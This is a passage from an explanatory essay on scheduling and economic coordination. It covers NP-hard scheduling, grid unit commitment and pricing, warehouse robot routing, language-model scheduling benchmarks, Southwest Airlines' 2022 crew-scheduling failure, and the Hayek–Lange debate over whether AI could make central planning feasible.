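| B, C, A | B 0–1, C 1–6, A 6–9 | B 1–5, C 6–9, A 9–11 | Hour 11 |
| A, C, B | A 0–3, C 3–8, B 8–9 | A 3–5, C 8–11, B 11–15 | Hour 15 |

Starting with B gets machine 2 working early, and ending with A leaves machine 2 little to do after machine 1 finishes. No order can finish before hour 11, because machine 1 has nine hours of work and the last job then needs at least two hours on machine 2.

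With three machines in a row, nobody knows a scheduling rule that is both fast and always right. Michael Garey, David Johnson and Ravi Sethi proved in 1976 that the problem is NP-hard.

One puzzle is to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 split into 4 + 6 and 2 + 3 + 5, but no known method is fast for every long list of large numbers. The puzzle becomes a scheduling problem when each number is a job that needs only machine 2, for that many hours, and an added long job needs ten hours on machine 1, one hour on machine 2 and ten hours on machine 3.

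For everything to finish by hour 21, the long job can never wait, so it must occupy machine 2 from hour 10 to hour 11. That leaves machine 2 with two gaps of exactly ten hours, and the small jobs need twenty hours in total. They fit only if the numbers split into two groups that each add up to ten. A fast method for three-machine scheduling would therefore solve the splitting puzzle quickly. Every problem in the class NP can be translated into the splitting puzzle in a similar way. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

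Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem. If they are right, this limits any program, however intelligent, but only in the worst cases, as with equilibrium prices. A particular factory's problem may still be easy to solve, and a schedule within one or two per cent of the optimum may be easy to find.

### How solvers avoid checking everything

Twenty jobs can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. Branch-and-bound avoids most of that work by ruling out whole groups of orders at once.

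Suppose a program has already found the 11-hour schedule above and is checking whether a better one exists. If an order starts with C, machine 2 can't begin until hour 5 and then has nine hours of work, so the order can't finish before hour 14. The program discards all of these orders without working out any in full. Orders that start with A can't finish before hour 12, so it discards those too. Only orders that start with B are left, and they can't beat 11 hours either, by the argument about machine 1.

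A constraint solver adds a second technique, called propagation, which uses each constraint to narrow the remaining choices. Suppose task X takes three hours and has to end by hour 5, so it must start by hour 2. Task Y needs the same machine, takes two hours and can't start before hour 1. If Y went first, X couldn't start until hour 3, which is too late. So X has to go first, and because it takes three hours, Y can't start before hour 3. One deduction like this often leads to others. During the American broadcast spectrum auction, a related type of solver checked whether television stations would still fit on the remaining channels.

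Solvers can also stop early and report how far their best schedule might be from optimal. If the best schedule found takes 102 hours, and the solver has proved that none can take less than 100 (the lower bound), the optimality gap is at most 2 per cent. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test problem with 100 jobs that each visit 1,000 machines, making 100,000 operations. OptalCP, a commercial solver, found a schedule within 2.1 per cent of the lower bound in three hours.

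### Choosing which power stations run

PJM runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C. Each day it chooses which generating units will run in each hour of the next day, a task engineers call unit commitment. According to PJM's manual, as quoted in ps-wiki's *Energy Market*, the objective is to serve demand and meet reserve requirements at the least cost.

A simplified version shows the structure. For unit $i$ in hour $t$, let $u_{it}$ be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, let $s_{it}$ be 1 if it starts up in that hour, and let $p_{it}$ be its output. Each unit has a cost per megawatt-hour $c_i$, an hourly cost of being on $f_i$, and a start-up cost $g_i$. The program chooses these variables to

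$$\min \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\left(c_i p_{it}+f_i u_{it}+g_i s_{it}\right).$$

The main constraints are as follows.

| Constraint | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | $\sum_i p_{it}=D_t$ | Output equals demand in every hour |
| Output limits | $m_i u_{it}\le p_{it}\le M_i u_{it}$ | A unit that is on stays between its minimum and maximum, and a unit that is off produces nothing |
| Start-up | $s_{it}\ge u_{it}-u_{i,t-1}$ | Going from off to on counts as a start |
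| Reserve | $\sum_i (M_i u_{it}-p_{it})\ge R_t$ | Running units keep spare capacity for emergencies |
| Minimum running time | $u_{i\tau}\ge s_{it}$ for the next $L_i$ hours $\tau$ | A unit that starts has to stay on for a while |

Transmission lines add limits of their own, because power from a cheap plant is no use if the lines to the city are full.

Iowa State University's *Unit Commitment* identifies two features that make the problem hard. The on/off decisions must be whole numbers, and constraints link one hour to the next. Linear programming is a fast method for problems whose variables can take fractional values, but it can't handle these features by itself, according to *Unit Commitment*, a manual from the software company Energy Exemplar.

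Until the mid-2000s, American grid operators used Lagrangian relaxation, which works much like Walras's auctioneer, except that a program computes each unit's most profitable schedule at the proposed prices. PJM led the change to mixed-integer programming, which schedules all the units together. The solver first lets the on/off variables take fractional values, such as 0.4. This easier problem still permits every real schedule, so its minimum cost is a lower bound on the true minimum. The solver then picks a unit with a fractional value, considers the cases "on" and "off" separately, and continues by branch-and-bound.

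The operator stops the solver when the gap is small enough or time runs out. On a day that costs $50 million, a gap of 0.1 per cent means that a perfect schedule would save at most about $50,000. Even so small a difference can matter a lot to a plant's owner, because swapping two plants with similar costs barely changes the total but decides which of them gets paid to run.

### When no price clears the market

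Sometimes no single price would lead power plants to choose the optimal schedule on their own. Suppose demand in one hour is 120 megawatt-hours. Plant A can produce up to 100 at $20 per megawatt-hour. Plant B can also produce up to 100, at $30, but costs $1,000 to start. The cheapest schedule runs A at full output and has B produce the other 20, for a total cost of $3,600.

No price makes 20 the most profitable output for B. Below $40, B loses money at any output, so it stays off and supply falls 20 short of demand. Above $40, B earns the most by producing 100, which is 80 too many. At exactly $40, it breaks even by staying off or by producing 100, but loses money anywhere in between.

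Suppose the operator sets the price at $30, the cost of one more megawatt-hour. B then earns $600, spends $1,600 and needs a side payment of $1,000 to break even. Grid operators call these side payments uplift or make-whole payments. Consumers pay $4,600 in total.

Another approach is to compute prices as if B could be partly switched on. One fifth of B would produce 20 megawatt-hours for $600 plus $200, a fifth of the start-up cost, or $40 per megawatt-hour. At that price, B still loses $800 and needs a side payment, while consumers pay $5,600. The operator has to weigh a lower bill against a price that reflects more of the cost of supply. PJM sets the plants' output in one run and computes prices in a second, which since 2021 has treated some quick-starting units roughly this way.

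Rules like these are revised often. PJM's manual for its energy markets had reached revision 132 by September 2024 (PJM, 2024). Engineers also keep improving the mathematics. At MISO, the grid operator for much of the American Midwest, they found a better way to write the generators' cost curves, which cut solving time by about 30 per cent in some of the hardest cases.

### Routing robots without collisions

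Warehouse robots need schedules for space. The floor is usually a grid of squares, and two robots can't occupy the same square at the same moment or swap places head-on. Conflict-based search, which Guni Sharon and colleagues introduced in 2012, finds routes with the smallest total travel time in four steps:

1. Plan the shortest route for each robot as if the others weren't there.
2. Follow all the routes through time until two robots collide.
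3. Create two cases, each banning one of the two robots from that square at that moment, and plan a new route for the banned robot.
4. Take the case with the lowest total travel time so far and return to step 2, stopping when a case has no collisions.

Suppose two robots each have a four-step route, for a total of eight steps, and both reach the same crossing at step 2. The method considers two cases, each banning one of the robots from the crossing at that step. In either case the banned robot waits one step, which raises the total to nine, so the two plans are equally good. The method loses no solutions, because in any collision-free plan at least one of the two robots is somewhere else at step 2. The search always selects the case with the lowest total, and further bans cannot shorten routes, so the first collision-free case it selects is optimal.

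The weakness is that the cases multiply with each collision, so thirty separate collisions can produce about a billion combinations. Planners for large fleets therefore often plan only a few steps ahead or give some robots priority. This is faster, but it no longer guarantees the best plan and can lead to deadlock, where robots block one another in a ring.

*DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes four neural network designs that learn traffic patterns from the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. One design uses data from the area around each robot, while another treats the whole floor as an image. Two of the designs made good use of more data as the models grew. When Amazon announced DeepFleet in 2025, it claimed that the system would improve its robots' travel time by 10 per cent. The paper's comparison of the designs doesn't test that claim, because it measures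 how well they predict what the robots will do. DeepFleet is trained much as language models are, but on robot movements, so it remains a narrow system.

### Language models as schedulers

A language model can help with scheduling by writing the schedule itself or by translating a request in ordinary language into input for a solver.

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested the first approach on 200 business problems. It asked six models for complete answers without a solver and checked every constraint by program. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave feasible answers to 65 per cent of the problems, and 30.5 per cent of its answers were both feasible and within 0.1 per cent of the optimum. Averaged over the six models, 77 per cent of answers were feasible for job-shop problems, but only 0.8 per cent were for problems that required dividing workers' hours among tasks. In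 those problems, coverage, qualifications and balanced workloads constrain one another.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tests models on 1,132 problems from established collections, including factory schedules, construction-style projects, nurse rosters and university timetables. GPT-5.5 gave a feasible schedule for 55.9 per cent of them, and the average over 13 models was 15.2 per cent. On a matched set of 470 problems, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 84.0 to 61.5 per cent when the descriptions used new names, phrasing and order, even though these changes did not affect which schedules were valid. The models ran at their default settings, so longer reasoning might have raised the scores.

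In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, the same researchers (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) then tested 13 models on 300 of the factory and project problems. Each model wrote schedules directly and also wrote code for CP-SAT, a free constraint solver. Five of the models show the range of results. The gap is how much longer the median feasible schedule was than the best known schedule.

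| Model | Schedule written directly: feasible | Gap | Through a solver: feasible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 36.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 18.3% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 16.7% | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 395.8% | 21.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 22.0% | 24.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |

Ten of the 13 models produced more feasible schedules with a solver, and three produced fewer. The solver's clearest advantage was in the quality of the schedules. GPT-5.5 had a median gap of zero, so at least half of its feasible schedules, covering at least 27 per cent of all the problems, matched the best known. Qwen's direct schedules were typically about five times as long as necessary. A feasible factory schedule is easy to write if length doesn't matter, because the jobs can run one at a time.

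When a model uses a solver, the weak point is the model's translation of the problem into solver input. The solver optimises whatever problem it receives, so if the model leaves out a constraint, the resulting schedule may violate it. Sharma and Sharma reduced such errors with a small language of only seven kinds of statement, such as "this task comes before that one". A conventional program converts these statements into solver input. Qwen's feasibility rate rose from 21.7 to 55.3 per cent, close to the best result of any model, and its median gap fell to zero.

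Language models still often fail to formulate harder scheduling problems correctly. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) found that groups of language-model agents reliably formulated classical scheduling problems, but on two complicated problems about moving materials around a plant, only 44.4 and 14.8 per cent of their formulations were correct.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

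Even a good solver is of little use without a correct description of the current situation. Southwest Airlines learned this when a winter storm hit the United States just before Christmas 2022. *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023) gives the company's account, as its chief operating officer presented it to the Senate. The storm forced Southwest to cancel almost all its flights at Denver and, for part of that time, at Chicago Midway. A quarter of its flight crews were based at those two airports. Crews usually worked three-day sequences of flights, so a crew that couldn't start its sequence left flights uncovered across the country.

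Watterson said the crew scheduling software never stopped working. But cancellations came so late and so often that staff couldn't keep each crew's record up to date, and without current records the software couldn't reassign anyone. He said the company needed to add a function for fixing a large backlog of broken crew schedules.

The pilots' union, which had an interest in blaming management, gave the same committee a more critical account. *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Murray, 2023), the testimony of the union's president, describes two separate programs. One, Baker, rerouted aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. The other, SkySolver, reassigned crews and could contradict Baker's plan. Other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, according to Murray, so the solver alone doesn't explain the failure. He also quotes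 Southwest's chief executive as saying that the software had to solve problems "that were already in the past".

People took over the work. Murray cites a 26 December message in which Watterson said schedulers were routing crews with pencil and paper. They tracked crew members by hand, while pilots waited on the phone for hours to report where they were or find out where to go. To bring planes and crews back together, Southwest flew 517 aircraft without passengers, many on routes where it had cancelled the scheduled flights.

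That still wasn't enough, so on 26 December the company decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. This gave staff time to get people and aircraft into position, and Southwest returned to a normal schedule on 30 December. By the union's count, it had cancelled 16,700 flights. The Spokesman-Review's *‘We messed up’ in holiday travel meltdown* reports that the disruption affected about 2 million people and that other airlines recovered soon after the weather cleared.

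### Who has to be intelligent

The participants in a schedule often need very little intelligence. Power stations and warehouse robots, for example, need only follow instructions. Southwest's crews were capable, but the scheduling mechanism lacked simple information about where they were. One of the company's remedies was to give crews better tools for messaging the schedulers electronically, which doesn't require general intelligence in anyone.

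Scheduling mechanisms are mostly narrow. Southwest's system needed more capacity to repair schedules and a better connection between crews and aircraft, both of which are improvements to narrow software. Language models are useful for turning requests into solver input, but so far someone still has to check the translations.

The designer's work is more open-ended, and general-purpose models have begun to do parts of it. Albrecht and colleagues gave the 100,000-operation problem described above to Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5. The instructions specified the rules and a target but no method. In the best session, the agent first wrote four programs that tried to shorten a valid schedule but made little progress. After 42 minutes, it changed its approach. It fixed a finishing time in advance, gave each operation a time window that guaranteed that finish, allowed operations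 to clash on the machines, and searched for ways to remove the clashes.

The session took 102 minutes, cost about $10 and beat the best published result. It produced a narrow solver, which Albrecht and colleagues then ran unchanged on all ten problems in the same family, using 16 processor cores for 30 minutes per problem. The solver came within 1.6 per cent of the lower bound every time. Two commercial solvers with the same computing resources were between 2.4 and 5.3 per cent above that bound.

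Results on other problems were less consistent. On one, where the best known schedule took 412 time units, twelve sessions produced schedules of 404 to 479 units. In a set of 21 problems, robots carried work between machines, but processing took most of the time. An existing approach based on a commercial solver beat the agents' program on 20 of these and tied on the other.

People had also chosen problems with a fixed objective and answers that a program could check. Companies often have neither. They usually don't know the best possible result, as *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* points out, so they can't easily tell whether a model has formulated their problem correctly. Managers sometimes override scheduling software because they know about something it leaves out. On 26 December, Southwest's executives had to decide how many passengers to strand for three more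 days to get a clean restart, and the scheduling software had no objective for weighing one against the other.

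## Gathering dispersed knowledge

Southwest's crew software became useless once staff could no longer update it with the crews' locations. A program that coordinated a whole economy would need far more information, including what every firm can produce, at what cost, and what every household wants. Economists have argued for a century about whether any central body could collect and use that information. The debate began with socialist planning, but a café chain faces the same question when it decides how much to leave to its branch managers.

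### Could a planner do without markets?

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the dispute in 1920. Suppose a state owns all the factories, mines and machines, and its engineers have two designs for a bridge. One needs 5,000 tonnes of concrete and 1,000 tonnes of steel, and the other needs 1,000 tonnes of concrete and 3,000 tonnes of steel. The first design is cheaper only if a tonne of steel is worth more than two tonnes of concrete. The engineers can't work out what steel is worth from engineering alone, because that depends on what else people could make with it. In a market, rival owners bid for steel, and its price reflects those other uses. Mises argued that if the state owns all the steel and other producer goods, nobody trades them, so no real prices form and the planner can't compare costs.

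The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planner needs prices but not private owners. He argued that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, as Walras's auctioneer tries to do. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, quote the economist Robert Heilbroner, who recalled that this seemed simple because the board only had to watch the stocks in its warehouses, and that economists thought Lange had won. In 1990, with the Soviet system failing, Heilbroner wrote that Mises had been right.

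In 1967 Lange proposed that planners compute prices instead of finding them by trial and error. The conditions for equilibrium are a set of simultaneous equations, and he argued that a computer could solve them "in less than a second". He described the market as an old-fashioned computing device. He also conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would then have to rely on the market. He was right to concede this, because there is probably no fast way to compute equilibrium prices for every economy.

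In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) asked where the planner would get the numbers to put into the equations, a problem that arises before any computing begins. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle. Hayek thought that society could use such knowledge only if the people who have it made the decisions, or at least actively helped make them.

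These people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, which they can learn from prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. People who use tin then use less of it, without needing to know why the price rose.

Hayek's argument has at least three interpretations, and AI affects each one differently.

| What stops the planner | Where Hayek suggests it | What might overcome it |
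|---|---|---|
| There is too much data to send and process | Knowledge exists only as scattered bits held by separate individuals | Better communication and computing |
| People can't put what they know into words or figures | Some knowledge "cannot enter into statistics" | Learning from what people do |
| The data don't exist until people trade | People constantly acquire knowledge as well as communicate it | Another way of producing the knowledge |

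### Asking once or asking again

Computer scientists have tested the claim that a planner would need too much data by counting how much people would have to tell the planner. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had earlier compared command with Walras's auctioneer. Under command, everybody sends the planner a complete report and the planner sends back orders, so two exchanges are enough. Under the auctioneer, people only state what they would buy and sell at the latest prices, so each message is much shorter, but the exchange may go on for a long time.

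Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) proved theorems about this comparison in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*. Their simplest case has equal numbers of people and goods. Each person has a list of several goods, would be happy with any one of them, and knows only their own list. The planner tries to give as many people as possible a good from their list.

Suppose four neighbours share a bicycle, a drill, a ladder and a tent.

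| Person | Would accept |
|---|---|
| Ann | Bicycle or drill |
| Ben | Bicycle or ladder |
| Cara | Bicycle or tent |
| Dev | Bicycle only |

A planner who saw the lists could satisfy everyone by giving Ann the drill, Ben the ladder, Cara the tent and Dev the bicycle. Suppose instead that each person may only tell the planner the first acceptable good in alphabetical order. All four name the bicycle, and the planner has to hand out the other three goods without knowing who would accept them. If Ann gets the bicycle, Ben the drill, Cara the ladder and Dev the tent, only Ann is satisfied. A cleverer planner couldn't reliably do better, because people with different lists would have sent the same four messages.

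The planner does much better by asking again and using prices. Suppose a good is worth 1 to anyone who would accept it, and every good starts at a price of zero. In each round, everyone without a good names the one that would leave them best off at current prices. The planner gives each named good to one of the people who named it, even if someone else was holding it, and raises its price by 0.1.

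| Round | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four name the bicycle | Ann gets the bicycle, which now costs 0.1 |
| 2 | Ben names the ladder, Cara the tent, Dev the bicycle | Each gets what they named, so Ann loses the bicycle |
| 3 | Ann names the drill | Everyone is satisfied |

With four goods, this saves no communication. Naming one good out of four takes two bits (two yes-or-no answers), so the eight messages contain 16 bits. Four complete lists, with a yes or no for each good, would also take 16 bits.

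The saving appears as the numbers grow. With a million goods, a complete list takes a million bits, while naming one good takes 20. Dobzinski and colleagues proved that if each of a million people sends one 20-bit message by a fixed rule, in some cases the planner satisfies fewer than one in 4,000 of the people who could have been satisfied. If people instead name one of their acceptable goods at random, the guarantee improves to roughly one in 1,000. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee is about one in 100 with two rounds and one in 10 with five. A number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of people is enough to come within any chosen percentage of the best result.

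These are worst cases, and they only matter if messages have to be short. A million yes-or-no answers take up 125 kilobytes, less than an ordinary photograph, so a network could easily carry them. The bottleneck is the person, who would never answer a million questions. A program that already had its user's preferences could send all the answers at once.

The bound also doesn't apply to a planner who asks for information repeatedly. Dobzinski and colleagues exclude schemes like Lange's from their comparison because such schemes can imitate a market. Their theorems are therefore evidence against planners who ask only once, regardless of who owns the factories.

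### Goods that people want together

Communication becomes harder when each person wants several goods. If a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts, a mechanism with several rounds of questions can guarantee at least half of the greatest possible total value with a manageable amount of communication. With only one round, it can't guarantee anything close to half unless the messages grow almost exponentially with the number of goods. For 10,000 goods, shorter messages can guarantee at most about a tenth of the greatest possible value.

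Knowing roughly what people want makes a great difference, though. Dobzinski and colleagues cite a result for the case where each person's values are drawn independently from a distribution that everybody knows. Each person can then send one bid for each item, and giving every item to its highest bidder achieves at least half of the best possible total value on average. Machine learning is good at prediction, so this result seems to favour an AI planner. But independence is a strong condition. In a heatwave, for example, everybody wants a fan on the same day. No method with one round of short messages can do well for every pattern of linked demand.

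The worst difficulties arise when a bundle can be worth more than its parts. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved that the communication needed can then grow exponentially with the number of goods, however many rounds there are. For example, suppose two airlines want 40 airport slots, and each values a workable network at 1. An airline can build one with any 21 or more slots but not with 19 or fewer, and whether 20 are enough depends on which 20 it gets. Giving all the slots to one airline produces a total value of 1. The total can reach 2 only if the slots divide into two sets of 20 that each work for the airline receiving them.

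There are about 138 billion sets of 20, and each airline could have a separate answer for each. In the worst case, they would have to exchange at least 138 billion bits to find out whether a good division exists. This minimum applies to any market or planner, and to a superintelligent program if the airlines' answers have no pattern it could know beforehand.

Real preferences usually have patterns, which a language model may be able to use. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that act as intermediaries for bidders in auctions for bundles of items. A bidder describes what they want in ordinary language, and the program combines a language model with an established learning method to estimate their preferences. The best design reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth as many questions as older methods.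 This result comes from a test environment that Huang and colleagues built, so it may not carry over to a real auction where bidders have money at stake.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to problems such as assigning university courses. It reports better allocations with less mental effort from participants, and recommends careful study before anyone uses such a system in practice. People may have fewer questions to answer because a model can already predict some of what they want together, for example that a student who takes a chemistry lecture also needs the laboratory session. Someone with unusual wishes would still have to explain them, and people may have reasons not to answer honestly.

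### Know-how without words

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but can't fully put into words or data. For example, a baker can tell by touch when dough is ready but may be unable to explain how. Most of Hayek's examples are easier to put into words, such as a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is half empty. He objected that statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality or other details that may matter to a decision. A database that keeps every item separate avoids much of this problem.

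Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can also capture know-how that people can't state. Programs can learn it from transcripts, eye-tracking data and vehicle fleet records. Other programs can digitise old archives or find patterns nobody knew about, such as signs of fraud. Once the knowledge is in a database or a model's weights, copying it to headquarters costs almost nothing. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to infer experts' tacit knowledge from their decisions, put it into words and pass it on to novices.

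This works only if somebody has recorded the relevant behaviour. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) relates Collins and Thorne's argument that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed in conversation within small, closed groups of experts. They say language models can't currently reach this knowledge. Better recording might help, though perhaps people acquire such judgement only by taking part in those conversations.

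Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point out that rare situations leave little data to learn from, and that people often need fewer examples than machines do. People can be better at reading a face or handling an object. The two economists expect these advantages to shrink as AI improves, but not to disappear.

### When central control pays

Moving knowledge to headquarters makes central control possible, but central control may still be a bad idea. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model compares central and decentralized control, so it is one answer to Ronald Coase's question of why firms exist.

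In their example, a headquarters works with two café managers. Each of the three puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes, and they divide the income afterwards. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. A manager who owns her café has a stronger reason to make the effort, because she could still earn something if she fell out with headquarters.

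The coordination multiplier, $\lambda \geq 1$, is how many times as much a little extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one. Local autonomy, $\alpha$, is the share of a manager's extra yield, from 0 to 1, that she could obtain without headquarters.

The model divides the income using the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds when the three join one at a time in a random order. A manager joins last in a third of the orders. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining half, she joins before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, because the managers can't do business directly with each other.

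Let $V$ be the extra yield from a manager's effort when she works with headquarters and one café. The part of her incentive that comes from joining last is the same under both arrangements, so only the other two parts need comparing:

$$\text{Headquarters owns: } \tfrac{1}{6}\lambda V \qquad\qquad \text{Managers own: } \tfrac{1}{6}V+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha V$$

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if the left-hand side is larger, which simplifies to

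$$\lambda > 1+3\alpha.$$

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. Coordination has to multiply the yield by more than 1.3 if a manager could achieve a tenth of her extra yield alone, and by more than 2.5 if she could achieve half. Central ownership can be better even when the condition fails, because headquarters' effort may matter more than the manager's.

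The result changes if a café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge and she can't transfer it. Owning both cafés then doesn't help headquarters when it deals with only one manager, because the other manager's knowledge is missing. Central ownership gives headquarters no extra incentive and only takes away what each manager could earn alone, so the total is higher when the managers own the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this as a formal version of Hayek's conclusion. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the condition $\lambda > 1+3\alpha$ applies again.

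They add a limit on how much headquarters can process. With $N$ identical cafés, of which it can handle only $K$, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\alpha\right).$$

With 100 cafés and $\alpha = 0.1$, a headquarters that can handle 50 of them needs a multiplier above 2.2. If AI lets it handle all 100, a multiplier of about 1.1 is enough.

The model assumes that central direction never makes local effort less productive. A headquarters that misjudged a neighbourhood could easily make it less productive, so the condition for central control to be worthwhile applies only if the centre is competent. That competence depends on the AI and on the business.

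Some businesses centralised decisions with narrow systems that used very little AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its head office decided what each one would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. That fits their argument, but retailing has changed in many other ways since the 1970s.

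They also list reasons why decisions may remain dispersed. Local decision-makers can react faster in turbulent periods. Contracts between AI agents would be incomplete too, so an agent might need authority to act when something unforeseen happens. Privacy law can prevent a company from pooling data, and competition law can prevent it from growing. People may also insist on a human judge or pilot even where a machine would perform equally well.

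### Knowledge that trading creates

In Smith's experiments, each trader received a limit price before trading began, so a planner could in principle have collected these prices. In real markets, buyers often don't know what they would pay for something until they see it on sale next to the alternatives, and sellers don't know the cheapest way to make it until competition forces them to look.

Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that better computing can't replace the process of discovery that takes place through competition. *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (Conversable Economist, 2023) notes that socialists have said since the 1930s that planning would become more feasible as computers improved. If Boettke and Candela are right, more computing power won't help with knowledge that nobody has yet produced.

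Lange partly agreed with the premise but drew the opposite conclusion. In his 1967 essay, he observed that the television industry created the demand for television sets. Since present prices can't guide investment in goods that don't exist yet, he wanted planners to take long-term investment out of the market.

Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, also stressed that Hayek was concerned with creating information as much as with using it. Acemoglu doubted that even an all-powerful language model could deal with knowledge that can't enter into statistics. This second point is weaker, because language models learn from a great deal of material that isn't statistical.

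His other objections don't depend on what AI can know. Acemoglu wrote that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible. A planner with better data could be more dangerous if nobody could restrain it. Acemoglu also warned that markets may not keep information dispersed either, because a few companies develop the leading models and much of humanity could come to rely on the same one.

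Both replies appeared two years before Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, so they address the general argument for AI planning, not the model with $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. Dapprich and Greenwood have since answered Boettke and Candela in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, arguing that advances in technology do affect whether planning is feasible.

A planner could also run trials, for example by opening ten kinds of shop and closing those that failed. The disagreement is then whether discovery needs rival owners who risk their own money. An owner has a reason to look for opportunities and to stop when a venture fails, while an official may have no reason to do either. But large companies already run trials with other people's money. None of these writers offers an experiment that could settle the question, and faster computers wouldn't settle it either.

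### A simulated planner

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulates a planner and a market in the same randomly generated economies, with 150 industries in ten regions. The planner receives an estimate of demand, with an average error of 3.3 per cent, and calculates how much each industry has to produce. It uses a method devised by the economist Wassily Leontief, which accounts for the goods that industries use up in making other goods.

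Suppose each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel. Consumers want 95 tonnes of steel and no coal. If $s$ and $c$ are the tonnes of steel and coal produced, then

$$s = 95+0.1c, \qquad c=0.5s,$$

which gives 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. Five tonnes of the steel go to the coal mines. Solving such equations for 2,600 industries took about a hundredth of a second, so Lange was right about the speed for equations of this simple kind.

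The program compares the planner with two markets, in which 140 firms adjust to prices over ten periods. One of them, the "meta-market", has steadier prices and more reserve supply. A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality and pollution, with lower scores being better.

| Simulated economies | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
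|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five held back for testing | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| A further hundred | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner had the lowest average score in every economy. Fernández Salguero also ran a short automated search for conditions in which the meta-market would win and found none.

He then explains why this doesn't show that planning is better. The program assigned firms to industries at random and never let them move, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries had no firm. The planner could supply every industry. It also had information about how industries depend on one another, which the firms didn't use. The program always set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero.

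Even the scoring favoured the planner, because it compared total production with what consumers wanted. In the example above, it would credit the planner with 100 tonnes of steel, although the mines had used five of them. The planner also received an average of local information that was hidden from everyone else, the kind of knowledge Hayek thought a central body would struggle to collect.

The simulation leaves out the discovery of new products and, despite the paper's title, doesn't test polycentric planning. A polycentric system, in Elinor Ostrom's sense, has several partly independent centres that make their own decisions, but the simulated regions have no budgets and can't negotiate or appeal against the central plan. Fernández Salguero recommends giving planners and firms the same technology, letting firms enter new industries, and fitting the model to real data. Until someone does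 this, the results are mainly useful for showing which assumptions help the planner.

### What better AI could change

Some of these limits apply to any intelligence. If agents' preferences over bundles of goods have no pattern, finding the best division can take an impossible amount of communication. Signals also take time to travel. A message takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to make some decisions itself. Trading firms run their programs close to exchanges to reduce a much smaller delay. Even an economy run entirely by AI would have reasons to make some decisions locally.

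Other limits depend on how capable the AI is. Better models could process more reports, predict more of what people want, and learn more tacit knowledge from fewer examples. They might also be better at guessing which new products people will like, though somebody would still have to make and offer the products to find out whether the guesses were right.

Replacing prices with a planner also changes where intelligence is needed. A factory manager can respond to a higher price for tin without understanding the cause, and the mechanism that produced the price doesn't need to understand it either. A planner that tells the manager how much tin to use has to know what the factory could use instead and how much the substitute would hurt its products. A narrow system can do this if its designer has listed the relevant facts in advance, as Mrs. Fields did for cookies. But if a café manager notices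 roadworks that will keep customers away next week, and the form from headquarters has no place for them, somebody has to realise that they matter. General-purpose models may be most useful here, because the manager can tell them about the roadworks directly.

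## Incentives to tell the truth and keep to the plan

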